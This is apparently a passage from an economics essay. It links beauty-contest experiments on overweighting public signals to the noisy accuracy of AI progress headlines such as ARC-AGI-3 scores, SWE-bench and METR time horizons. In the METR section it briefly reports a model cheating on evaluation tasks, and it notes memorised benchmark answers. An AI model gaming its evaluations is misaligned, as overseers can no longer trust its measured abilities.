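Morris and Shin's model predicts an exact weight for the public signal, so economists can test it by paying people to play the game. Cornand and Heinemann ran 18 sessions with 288 people, mainly students in Strasbourg, for *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games* (2010).

In each round, the computer paired every participant with an anonymous partner and picked a secret number between 50 and 450. Both partners saw the same hint, the public signal, and each also saw a private hint. All hints fell within 10 of the secret number, and every error in that range was equally likely. Each participant then chose a number. When r was 1/2, she started the round with 200 points and lost the square of her distance from the secret number plus the square of her distance from her partner's choice. Cornand and Heinemann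 set other values of r by changing how much each distance counted.

The two hints were equally accurate, so accuracy alone justifies a weight of 0.5 on the public one, and the equilibrium formula simplifies to 1/(2 − r). Six control sessions ran the stages in a different order from the twelve main sessions. The observed weights are averages over the two halves of each stage.

| Coordination motive (r) | Rounds | Weight predicted in equilibrium | Observed, main sessions | Observed, control sessions |
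|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 0.57 | 0.52 | not played |
| 0.5 | 30 (control: 20) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Participants who cared only about the secret number weighed the hints about equally, as they should. When they also wanted to match each other, they gave the public hint more weight, and that weight increased with r. But when r was 1/4 or 1/2, they made less than half of the predicted adjustment. At 1/4, the weight on the public hint was not reliably different from its value at 0, and participants did not move closer to equilibrium over the rounds at either 1/4 or 1/2.

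Experience in earlier stages affected how much weight participants gave the public hint. In the main sessions, they reached the r = 1/2 stage just after one in which only matching counted, and they gave the hint more weight than the control group did. Cornand and Heinemann think the matching stage had taught them how useful a shared hint is.

When r was 1, the secret number no longer mattered, and two partners who both copied the public hint would have earned the full 100 points every round. Many did not copy it, and participants in the main sessions averaged 77 points, while pairs in a control stage who saw only the public hint averaged 92. The useless private hint may have lowered scores, but the two groups also had different amounts of practice, so Cornand and Heinemann did not settle whether it did. They cite an experiment by Fehr and colleagues that does find such harm.

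### Thinking one or two levels deep

Cornand and Heinemann suggest that people stop reasoning early. In their terms, a *level-1* player picks her best estimate of the secret number, overlooking that the public hint is a better guide to her partner's choice. A *level-2* player assumes her partner is at level 1 and chooses the best reply. Each higher level chooses the best reply to the level below, moving closer to equilibrium. In the running example, the manager who gives the score a weight of 0.32 is at level 2.

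In the experiment, a level-2 player gives the public hint a weight of 0.5 + r/4, which is 0.63 when r is 1/2. Cornand and Heinemann describe average behaviour as closer to level 2 than to equilibrium, but the observed weights of 0.57 and 0.53 are between the level-1 and level-2 weights.

Cornand and Heinemann also asked participants to guess their partner's estimate of the secret number. These guesses relied too little on the public hint, which suggests that some participants misjudged what their partners knew, as well as stopping their reasoning early. The published version, Cornand and Heinemann (2013), *Measuring agents’ reaction to private and public information in games*, emphasises this misjudgement, although they calculated that it could account for only part of the gap.

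Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2014) tested how well levels of reasoning predict choices in a related game. According to Baeriswyl and Cornand's summary, the levels predicted best when players strongly wanted to match each other's choices and had the same information. People judging AI progress often have different private evidence, so the levels may describe them less well.

Shallow reasoning weakens Morris and Shin's case against publishing, because by their measure publishing a signal is worse than publishing nothing only if people give it more than twice the weight its accuracy justifies. If people put weight w on a public signal of precision α and the rest on private information of precision β, their average squared error is w²/α + (1 − w)²/β. This exceeds 1/β, the error with no public signal, exactly when w > 2α/(α + β).

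In the running example, accuracy justifies a weight of 0.2 on the benchmark score, so the limit is 0.4. Managers in equilibrium exceed it with their weight of 0.5, but managers at level 2 do not. If f is the accuracy-based weight, a level-2 player uses

f × [1 + r(1 − f)]

and the bracket is always less than 2. So a group of level-2 players is never worse off with a public signal than without one.

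Cornand and Heinemann proved the stronger result that every improvement in a public signal raises the welfare of level-2 players. In the running example, managers in equilibrium would be better off with no score (V = −0.25) than with either the usual score or a poor one that typically misses by 20 points. If managers reason at level 2 instead, the poor score raises V to −0.243 and the usual one raises it to −0.218.

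The result partly reverses if society gains when people match one another. More precise private signals can then lower the welfare of level-2 players, because they already rely on private evidence more than is good for the group. Cornand and Heinemann (2015) returned to the welfare question in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, using the weights people chose in experiments instead of the equilibrium weights.

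Their own experiment could not have shown that publishing the public hint did harm. When the public and private hints are equally accurate, publishing does harm only if participants give the public hint a weight above 1. Even participants who copied it exactly, a weight of 1, would have been no further from the truth than with their private hints alone. Testing for harm requires a public hint that is less accurate than the private one.

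### When people misjudge accuracy

Baeriswyl and Cornand varied the accuracy of the public hint. The figures here come from the working-paper version, Cornand and Baeriswyl (2014), *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest*. The 108 participants, mainly students in Lyon, played in groups of six for 30 rounds. The private hint was always within 10 of the secret number. The public hint was within 10 for ten rounds, within 5 for ten and within 20 for ten, and participants knew which range applied.

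In every round, each participant first gave her best estimate of the secret number, then chose a number that paid more the closer it was to both the secret number and the group's average choice. Because both answers come from the same person, the researchers can separate how well she judges accuracy from how much she adjusts to match the group. Twelve groups played with r at 0.85 and six with r at 0.5. Each cell of the table gives the weight the public hint should get in theory, then the weight participants gave it.

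| Public hint falls within | Estimate of the secret number | Choice when r = 0.5 | Choice when r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.09 / 0.36 | 0.16 / 0.48 | 0.39 / 0.61 |

Participants gave the public hint more weight when it was more accurate, but they adjusted too little. Even when they were only making estimates and had no reason to match each other, they gave the least accurate public hint four times its proper weight and the most accurate one too little.

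This fits poorly with Morris and Shin's model, which assumes that people judge accuracy correctly and overweight public signals only because they want to match. When the public hint was most accurate, participants who wanted to match still gave it less weight than its accuracy alone justified, though wanting to match brought them closer to the right weight. When the hint was least accurate, participants would have given it too much weight anyway, and wanting to match made them give it even more.

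Baeriswyl and Cornand conclude that misjudged accuracy matters more than overreaction to common knowledge. That is clearly true when r is 0.5. With the least accurate public hint, participants gave the hint about 0.39 more weight than the ideal of 0.09. About 0.28 of that excess was already present in their estimates, and only 0.11 came from the wish to match others. When r was 0.85, the two causes were nearly equal, at 0.27 and 0.25.

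The experimental design may explain some of the misjudgement. When all errors in a range are equally likely, an imprecise hint often adds nothing to a precise one, so the ideal weight on the worst hint is only 0.09. With the bell-shaped errors of Morris and Shin's model, the ideal weight on a signal a quarter as precise as the private one would be 0.2. A weight of 0.36 would still be too high, but by less.

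The mistake also affects how people use private information. The two weights had to add up to 1, so participants who trusted an imprecise public hint too much also trusted a precise private one too little. Anyone who tends to settle somewhere between two hints will make both errors. Dale and Morgan found in a 2012 experiment that people overreact more to less precise public signals, and attributed this to "endpoint aversion", a dislike of choosing the extremes of a range. Baeriswyl and Cornand doubt that this is the whole explanation, because their own participants often chose the extremes.

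Whatever its cause, the error can make a harmless signal harmful. The least accurate public hint was a quarter as precise as the private hint, as in the running example, so it would again do harm if its weight exceeded 0.4. Participants gave it an average weight of 0.48 when r was 0.5 and 0.61 when r was 0.85. With only their private hints, their choices would typically have missed the secret number by 5.8. At the observed weights, they would typically have missed by about 6.3 and 7.4. These figures are rough because they assume everyone used the average weight in every round. In Morris and Shin's model, a public signal can't do harm when r is 0.5 or less, but here it seems to do some when r is 0.5.

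In Dale and Morgan's experiment, as Cornand and Baeriswyl describe it, people made better decisions when they received an additional private signal of lower quality, but they gave an inaccurate public signal too much weight, which lowered their welfare. Dale and Morgan did not ask participants for their estimates, so their results cannot show how much of the extra weight came from misjudging the signals' accuracy.

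These findings weaken the welfare argument based on shallow reasoning, which assumes that level-1 players weigh the evidence correctly. Baeriswyl and Cornand found that low levels of reasoning fit their data only if each level starts from participants' actual estimates, including their mistakes. They say this brings back the concern about transparency when public information is poor. The finding also counts against making public signals vaguer to reduce overreaction, because people may not sufficiently reduce the weight they give those signals.

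For AI, the worry is that readers will overweight noisy headlines. Baeriswyl and Cornand's participants knew the exact range of every error and still gave the noisiest signal too much weight. A reader who learns only that Anthropic has doubled its pace of improvement, without METR's range of 1.3 to 3, knows much less about how far off the figure could be. We can only infer that such readers would overweight it in the same way, but the inference doesn't require that they want to match anyone.

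### Choosing what to read

Baeriswyl and colleagues tested their model of divided attention with 144 participants in groups of six. Participants chose how closely to read each of two sources, only one of which had a shared error. Each group played two games of 15 rounds.

| Game | Attention to the shared source: predicted / observed | Weight on it: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 / 0.33 | 0.25 / 0.37 |
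| Mostly matching (r = 0.85) | 1 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.64 |
| Mostly matching, with no choice of attention | – | 0.87 / 0.68 |

Participants paid more than twice as much attention to the shared source when they wanted to match, as the theory predicts. The weight they gave it rose by 0.27, less than half of the predicted 0.62. The increase was smaller than predicted because they gave the source too much weight when only accuracy counted and too little when they wanted to match.

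Baeriswyl and colleagues also asked participants what they expected others to choose, which let them identify the causes of the shortfall in the matching game. Participants paid too little attention to the shared source, which lowered its weight by about 0.10, and underestimated how much others would follow it, which lowered the weight by another 0.14. Other errors were small. Most participants reasoned at levels between 0 and 2, so the average does not describe a typical participant.

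Habit also affected attention. People who started with the accuracy game paid less attention to the shared source when they later played the matching game, and those who started with the matching game kept paying it more attention afterwards. A reader of AI news could similarly keep watching a familiar chart after her reasons for watching it had changed, though the experiment lasted only an hour and a half.

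### Telling fewer people, or telling them less clearly

In their experiment on central bank disclosures, Baeriswyl and Cornand compared two ways of publishing that should reduce the weight people put on a public signal. Under *partial publicity*, only some people see the signal. Under *partial transparency*, everyone sees it, but each person reads it with their own error, as with an ambiguous speech.

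The 126 participants played in groups of seven for 45 rounds, with r at 0.85. In the partial-publicity condition, five members of each group saw the public hint, and the other two could only choose their private hint. The public hint was as accurate as the private one in twelve groups and less accurate in six. Each cell shows the predicted weight, then the observed weight.

| How the group received the public hint | Equally accurate | Less accurate |
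|---|---|---|
| Clearly, to all seven | 0.87 / 0.68 | 0.82 / 0.74 |
| Clearly, to five: weight among those five | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.61 / 0.70 |
| Clearly, to five: average over all seven | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.43 / 0.50 |
| Blurred, to all seven | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.47 |

Both methods lowered the average weight on the public hint by roughly as much as Baeriswyl and Cornand had intended. But partial publicity worked only because two people did not see the hint. The five who saw it should have given it less weight, knowing that the others had not seen it. Yet where the hints were equally accurate, they gave it about the same weight as when everybody saw it. The weight a participant gave the hint under full publicity strongly predicted the weight she gave it under partial publicity, but not the weight she gave a blurred hint. Baeriswyl and Cornand infer that informed people disregard how many others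 are uninformed.

Leaving some players uninformed was also unfair to them. In the equally accurate case, informed players earned an average of 270 points a round while uninformed players lost 75.

Participants also did not clearly trust a less accurate public hint less. When everyone saw the hint clearly, they gave it a weight of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for the more accurate hint, although theory predicts a lower weight for the less accurate one. Different people played the two versions and the difference was not quite statistically significant, so this doesn't show that inaccuracy raises trust, but it fits the evidence that people respond weakly to accuracy. The weight of 0.74 is more than twice the roughly 0.31 that the hint's precision justifies, so this is another case in which the public hint took choices further from the truth than private hints alone would have.

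### Evidence from lenders and central banks

Researchers can rarely observe the private evidence of real investors, so field tests are scarce, and Cornand and Heinemann cite two. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2009) studied companies that borrow from several lenders. When information about a company became public, defaults rose on average, the company's debt fell permanently, and it borrowed from fewer lenders. A lender who already knew of a problem has a new reason to withdraw once the other lenders know too, because they may withdraw first. It is hard in any such study to separate this response from that of lenders who have learned something new.

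Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2007) studied how markets responded to public statements by members of the committee that sets American interest rates. They argue that imprecise public information made the committee's later decisions harder to predict, in line with Morris and Shin's theory. They measured how well markets predicted, not how much weight individual investors gave a statement, so their evidence supports the theory only indirectly.

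Central banks' promises about future interest rates affect the economy less than standard models predict, which economists call the forward guidance puzzle. Some economists suggest that the promises never become common knowledge, and others that people reason through too few levels. Baeriswyl and colleagues see support for both explanations in their experiment, because participants who paid too little attention to a shared source could not be sure that others had read it closely either.

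### What students playing for euros can tell us

In a laboratory experiment, the researchers choose r, so they can make players care more about matching, keep everything else unchanged, and watch the weight on the public signal rise. Nobody can do this with investors or governments. The experiments therefore give good evidence that the wish to match causes overweighting, but they don't measure how strongly any real group wants to match.

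The size of the effect is much less certain, because the players had little to gain from being exact. In Cornand and Heinemann's main sessions with r at 1/2, a participant who moved from the typical weight of 0.57 to her best reply of about 0.64 would have gained less than one point a round, or about five cents over the 30-round stage at their exchange rate. A fund manager has far more to gain from guessing correctly how others will respond to an AI headline, and may have spent years learning how they usually respond. She could easily come closer to equilibrium than the students did.

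Professionals might also judge accuracy better, but their task is harder. The students knew how far each hint could be from the truth and learned the right answer after every round. An investor has to guess the error in a benchmark score and may wait years to learn whether a forecast of AI progress was right. Without quick feedback, she could easily go on overweighting a poor signal.

The experiments resemble government decisions least. A government may decide only once whether to restrict a technology, after its advisers have debated the evidence. Debate could correct a misreading of the headline figure, or it could lead advisers to give that figure more weight because it is the only one they have all seen. None of these experiments let participants talk to each other before they chose.

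## How accurate the headline AI indicators are

Unlike the students in the laboratory, readers of AI news often aren't told how large the error in a number might be. Whether Morris and Shin's harmful case could arise for them depends on how much common noise each headline contains and how much more accurate the readers' own evidence is.

### One model, two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve every game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

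The difference was the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI had designed to keep Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long games. ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before acting.

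| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with its own developer's features. Astra did far better with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Both measures are reasonable, but a reader who compares scores from the two makes a large error.

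TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, used results from different harnesses. TNW admitted that it had printed the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so 37 points of the 92-point gap came from the change of harness.

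OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as a game went on. Letting Sol keep its reasoning and summarise its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. If both models get a working memory, the rise from Sol to Astra is therefore about 60 points, but this figure is rough because the two scores come from different sets of games.

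Other companies' models may gain as much. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. If that is right, much of Astra's apparent lead over Opus 5 came from a difference in software.

The higher score has also stopped being informative. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100.0% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in November on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. The record score rose by a tenth of a point, while the Standard score rose by almost eight points.

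Scores can change on the day they are published. TNW reports, citing *Fortune*, that OpenAI altered five figures in Astra's launch post after it went up. The hallucination rate listed for Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath dropped from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations have a few points of noise, depending on the model version, scaffolding and run.

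### Tests with faulty marking

A benchmark can also mark answers incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report from a software project and checks its repair with the project's own tests. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 and withdrew its support for it in February 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes the three faults OpenAI found. Some tests rejected correct repairs that didn't match an unstated detail, such as a function name. Others checked for behaviour that wasn't in the task description. And because the tasks were public, models may have seen the answers in training.

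OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A flawless programmer might therefore have scored no more than 84%. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, and the net error in any one model's score is unknown.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later after its engineers judged about 30% of the public tasks broken. By then, the top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the answers, or the tests may have been too lenient.

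Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that gives some idea of how much memorisation can affect scores. On two older coding benchmarks, they found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most like their training data and on those least like it. OpenAI and Anthropic still report their scores on these tests, but now add footnotes about memorisation.

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath has had similar trouble. In June 2026 its developer, the research group Epoch AI, published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The correction makes later scores more accurate, but the earlier scores have already circulated and can't be compared directly with the new ones.

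Corrections don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. TecnoAndroid reports that Stanford researchers Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong checked 56 widely used AI benchmarks with methods that psychologists use to check human tests. They looked at whether tests of the same ability give similar results, and found that the results contradicted one another. In one test of social bias, a model is told that John and Mary are both on their way to the gym and must say who is stronger. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model can pass by recognising the trick even if it is biased, or fail by misreading the question even if it isn't.

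Astra's launch is an example of such disagreement. Its score on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness was eight times Sol's. But on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles by combining many tests into one number, Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, according to TNW. An investor could have concluded from the same release that Astra was a large improvement or no improvement at all, depending on which score they looked at.

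The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are broken but can be fixed. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning" and says he has studied why they have driven progress despite their faults. One possible reason is that a test can rank models roughly correctly without showing how far apart they are. The ranking may be all that researchers need to choose between two methods, but an investor or official who wants to know how fast AI is improving also needs to know the size of the gaps.

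### Task lengths and months of progress

Much of the appeal of METR's time horizons is that they measure distances, in hours. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite, and the best models have reached that range.

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours, according to Aigazine. In March METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR later put Claude Mythos Preview between 8.5 and 55 hours. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which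 the model had cheated.

Because the horizon has been doubling about every four months, errors in it are easier to compare in months of progress than in hours. Any error can be restated as the number of months of progress that would change the horizon by the same factor.

| Source of error or choice | Effect on the horizon | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Too few long tasks (Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours) | Typically off by a factor of 1.9 | About 4 months |
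| Human times too long or too short | Up to a factor of 2.3 either way | About 5 months |
| Leaving out people who failed a task | 22% to 32% too low | 1.5 to 2 months |
| Switching to a new set of tasks (GPT-5) | Up 55% | 2.5 months |
| Asking for 80% success, not 50% (Opus 4.5) | 27 minutes, not 4 hours 49 | About 14 months |
| How to score cheating (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 11.3 hours to over 270 | More than 18 months |

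Every METR time horizon depends on how long the tasks take humans. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, but for some tasks it relies on experts' estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. If they were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR suspects that its human times are too long, which would make the horizons too high, because the hired professionals know less about each project than people who work on it every day.

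The doubling time is much steadier, and ErnestScribbler found that it moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that inflates all the horizons by the same factor raises the whole curve without changing its slope. So METR's chart may be a good guide to how fast models are improving on such tasks, even if it is a poor guide to what a model can do today. The main exception would be an error that grows with task length, which could change the doubling time. This could happen if METR's better human testers tended to take the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

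Changing the tasks can also change the estimated growth rate. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth from about 4.6 times a year to 6.9.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. On METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rises steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the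 fast growth in METR's time-horizon chart may come from the range below 30 minutes.

The last two rows of the table show that results depend heavily on choices that headlines rarely mention. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's figures at both 50% and 80% success, and at 80% it did no better than older models. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of current AI. METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and that measuring at 99% would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

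Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and says the human sample was small and biased towards METR's own peers. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and expects horizons in other fields to differ by several orders of magnitude. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks in its own researchers' work that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They did 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code to run models. The agents' 50% point was therefore somewhere near two to four hours, whereas METR's chart had reached at least 16 hours months earlier. Because the models and tasks differ, this gap is only a rough measure of how far the chart would mislead someone who read it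 as a forecast of real research.

METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, though the human times for the longer ones are estimates, as Newsroom America reported. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

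METR also has a measure in dollars, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would make the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the problem of training a small language model faster. The six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Two of them, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, had seemed to make progress, but METR found that their gains were random noise. The human figures came from an AI's estimate and interviews with two people, so this measure is also noisy.

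### Twice as fast, give or take

METR's finding about Anthropic is a ratio of two rates of progress, so an error in either rate changes it. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. It was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

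METR suggested that figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. According to Infobae, METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement.

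The true pace could equally be higher. Anthropic gave a speed-up of 1.7 when it described its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got 1.9, mainly because it could include unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once rather than accelerated.

### Compute, cost and government tests

Compute figures would not have shown this speed-up. The Indian Express reported that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Epoch AI had found the same weakness a year earlier, when it estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training. Companies also use a great deal of compute outside training runs. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth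 of AI agents a day in October 2026.

Published costs are easy to misread in the other direction. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million. It multiplied the chip-hours of the final training run by a rental price of $2 an hour, and it stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure may well be accurate for that run, but it is a mistake to read it as the cost of catching up with the leading developers, which would also include staff, failed attempts and buying the chips.

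Government testers usually measure narrower things than the pace of AI progress. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network, and the model took it over completely in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute noted that the network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the test couldn't show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks, which covered security and censorship as well as ability. A one-line verdict on such a comparison combines these measures, even though a country could be behind on one and level on another.

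The errors in agency results are probably smaller than those in a time horizon, because the agencies set their own conditions and often use private tests. The greater danger is that readers leave out the conditions when they repeat the results. If an attack on an undefended network is reported without the word "undefended", everyone who reads the shorter version makes the same mistake.

### Several headlines, one error

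Four indicators that agree often provide fewer than four independent pieces of evidence. Anthropic's 1.7 and METR's 1.9 share an index and most of their data. According to Brinsa, METR also calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private report, and this figure shares them too if that indicator draws on the same benchmarks. According to Fox, the International AI Safety Report uses METR's chart as a key reference and forecasters build on it, so agreement between their reports and the chart adds little evidence.

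Separate indicators can also share a flaw. Benchmarks need answers that a computer can mark, so most favour well-defined tasks, which are also the easiest to train models on. Naam calls this a selection bias and says it has hampered AI forecasting. METR's results fit his argument, since the models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. The bias affects SWE-bench, the capability indices and the time horizons alike, so averaging them doesn't remove it.

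The example of the managers, whose trials typically miss by 5 points and whose r is 3/4, illustrates the harm from double counting. Suppose they average four scores, each typically off by 10 points. The average would typically miss by 5 points if the errors were independent, but by 7.9 if half of each score's error variance were common to all four.

Managers who know about the overlap give the average a weight of 0.62, and their budgets typically miss by 5.2 points, about as much as with no scores. Managers who believe the four scores are independent give the average a weight of 0.80 and miss by 6.4 points. Four agreeing headlines therefore leave this second group worse off than none, although each score is as accurate as before.

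Some errors affect only some indicators. Harness problems distorted ARC-AGI-3 but probably had little effect on METR's chart, because METR chooses and adjusts the software for each model. The compute figures missed a speed-up that appeared in the benchmarks. Observers can use indicators with different weaknesses to correct one another, and they learn more from a few of these than from many similar ones.

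### Who knows better than the headline

Under Svensson's bound of one-eighth, making a headline more accurate can do harm only if its typical error is more than 2.8 times that of people's private evidence. Whether this is true for any audience of AI news depends on what that audience is trying to judge.

| Audience | What it is judging | Private evidence | Headline 2.8 times worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
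| AI developer | Its own models | Internal use, unreleased results | Sometimes |
| AI developer | Its rivals' progress | Little beyond public scores | Unlikely |
| Company with its own trials | How a tool does its work | Results on its own tasks | Plausible |
| Company with no trials | The pace of AI | News and sales material | No |
| Fund manager | The pace of AI | Hired experts, some company contacts | Unlikely |
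| Most officials | The pace of AI | Briefings, some confidential tests | Unlikely |

These are judgements, since nobody has measured how precise these groups' private information is. For Claude Opus 4.6, the headline horizon was typically off by a factor of 1.9. To be 2.8 times as accurate, a private estimate would have to come within about 26% of the true horizon, which even the developer might struggle to do. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring of cheating changed the estimate by a factor of four or more in either direction, so a private estimate within about 60% would be enough. OpenAI, whose staff used its models every day, could plausibly do that well.

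Developers' private evidence also has limits. Much of what METR saw inside Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and METR found that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Staff polled at Anthropic estimated the productivity gain from the newest model at around 12 times, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, even though both had nearly the same evidence. METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

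For the speed-up at Anthropic, the comparison depends heavily on which public signal people use. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies a typical error of about 17%. Anthropic's published figure of 1.7 was within 12% of METR's 1.9, so for anyone who had read it, the public figure was about as accurate as the private one. Someone who inferred from the public models alone that the pace had not changed was off by a factor of 1.9. On a log scale, that is about four times the private error and well past the bound.

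A defender of Svensson can make a strong case from this. Developers have the best private evidence, but they also produce many of the headlines, so the public figures contain part of what they know. Developers also care how far their rivals have got, and a public score is often their best evidence of that. Officials and most companies have no private evidence that is much better than the headlines. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic made a similar point in defending METR's inside review, when he wrote that outsiders and policy makers find it hard to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the companies. A more accurate headline nearly always helps people in that position.

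The figure of one-eighth assumes that society loses as much from scattered decisions as from a shared mistake, and the case for worrying starts by questioning that assumption. Under the earlier guesses for companies replacing staff with AI, an r of 0.4 and a λ of 2, publishing a headline does more harm than good once its typical error is 12% larger than that of the companies' own trials. This condition is easy to meet, because a company that has tested an AI tool on its own paperwork almost certainly knows more about that tool than it could learn from a general benchmark. For developers choosing how fast to go, with an r of 3/4 and a λ of 2, publishing does harm unless the headline is more accurate than their own evidence. Harm is plausible when the headline is about how good their own models are, and less so when it is about how close their rivals have come.

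Both arguments assume that people know how noisy the headline is. A manager who has read the 99.9% figure but not the 62.7% one has no reason to give the score less weight to allow for the harness. Officials with no tests of their own would follow the headline whether or not they wanted to match others, so all of its error passes into their decisions.

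## Episodes in which one AI headline moved many actors

A headline with a large error does harm only if people act on it. Several times since January 2025, companies have gained or lost billions of dollars in value within a day of one piece of AI news, and officials have sometimes responded too. But people would also react together to important news, so a large shared reaction is not in itself evidence that they gave the news too much weight.

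### How to tell overweighting from learning

When many people act on a headline, they may have learned something from it, overweighted it because they expect others to follow it, or misread it, like anyone who compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Observers of real events can't set the accuracy of the evidence as laboratory researchers do, so they have to rely on rougher signs to tell which explanation applies.

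| Question | If people learned something | If they overweighted the headline | If they misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they reverse course when someone corrected the number? | Yes, as far as the new figure justifies | Yes, but only once everyone knows about the correction | Yes, once they understand what the number meant |
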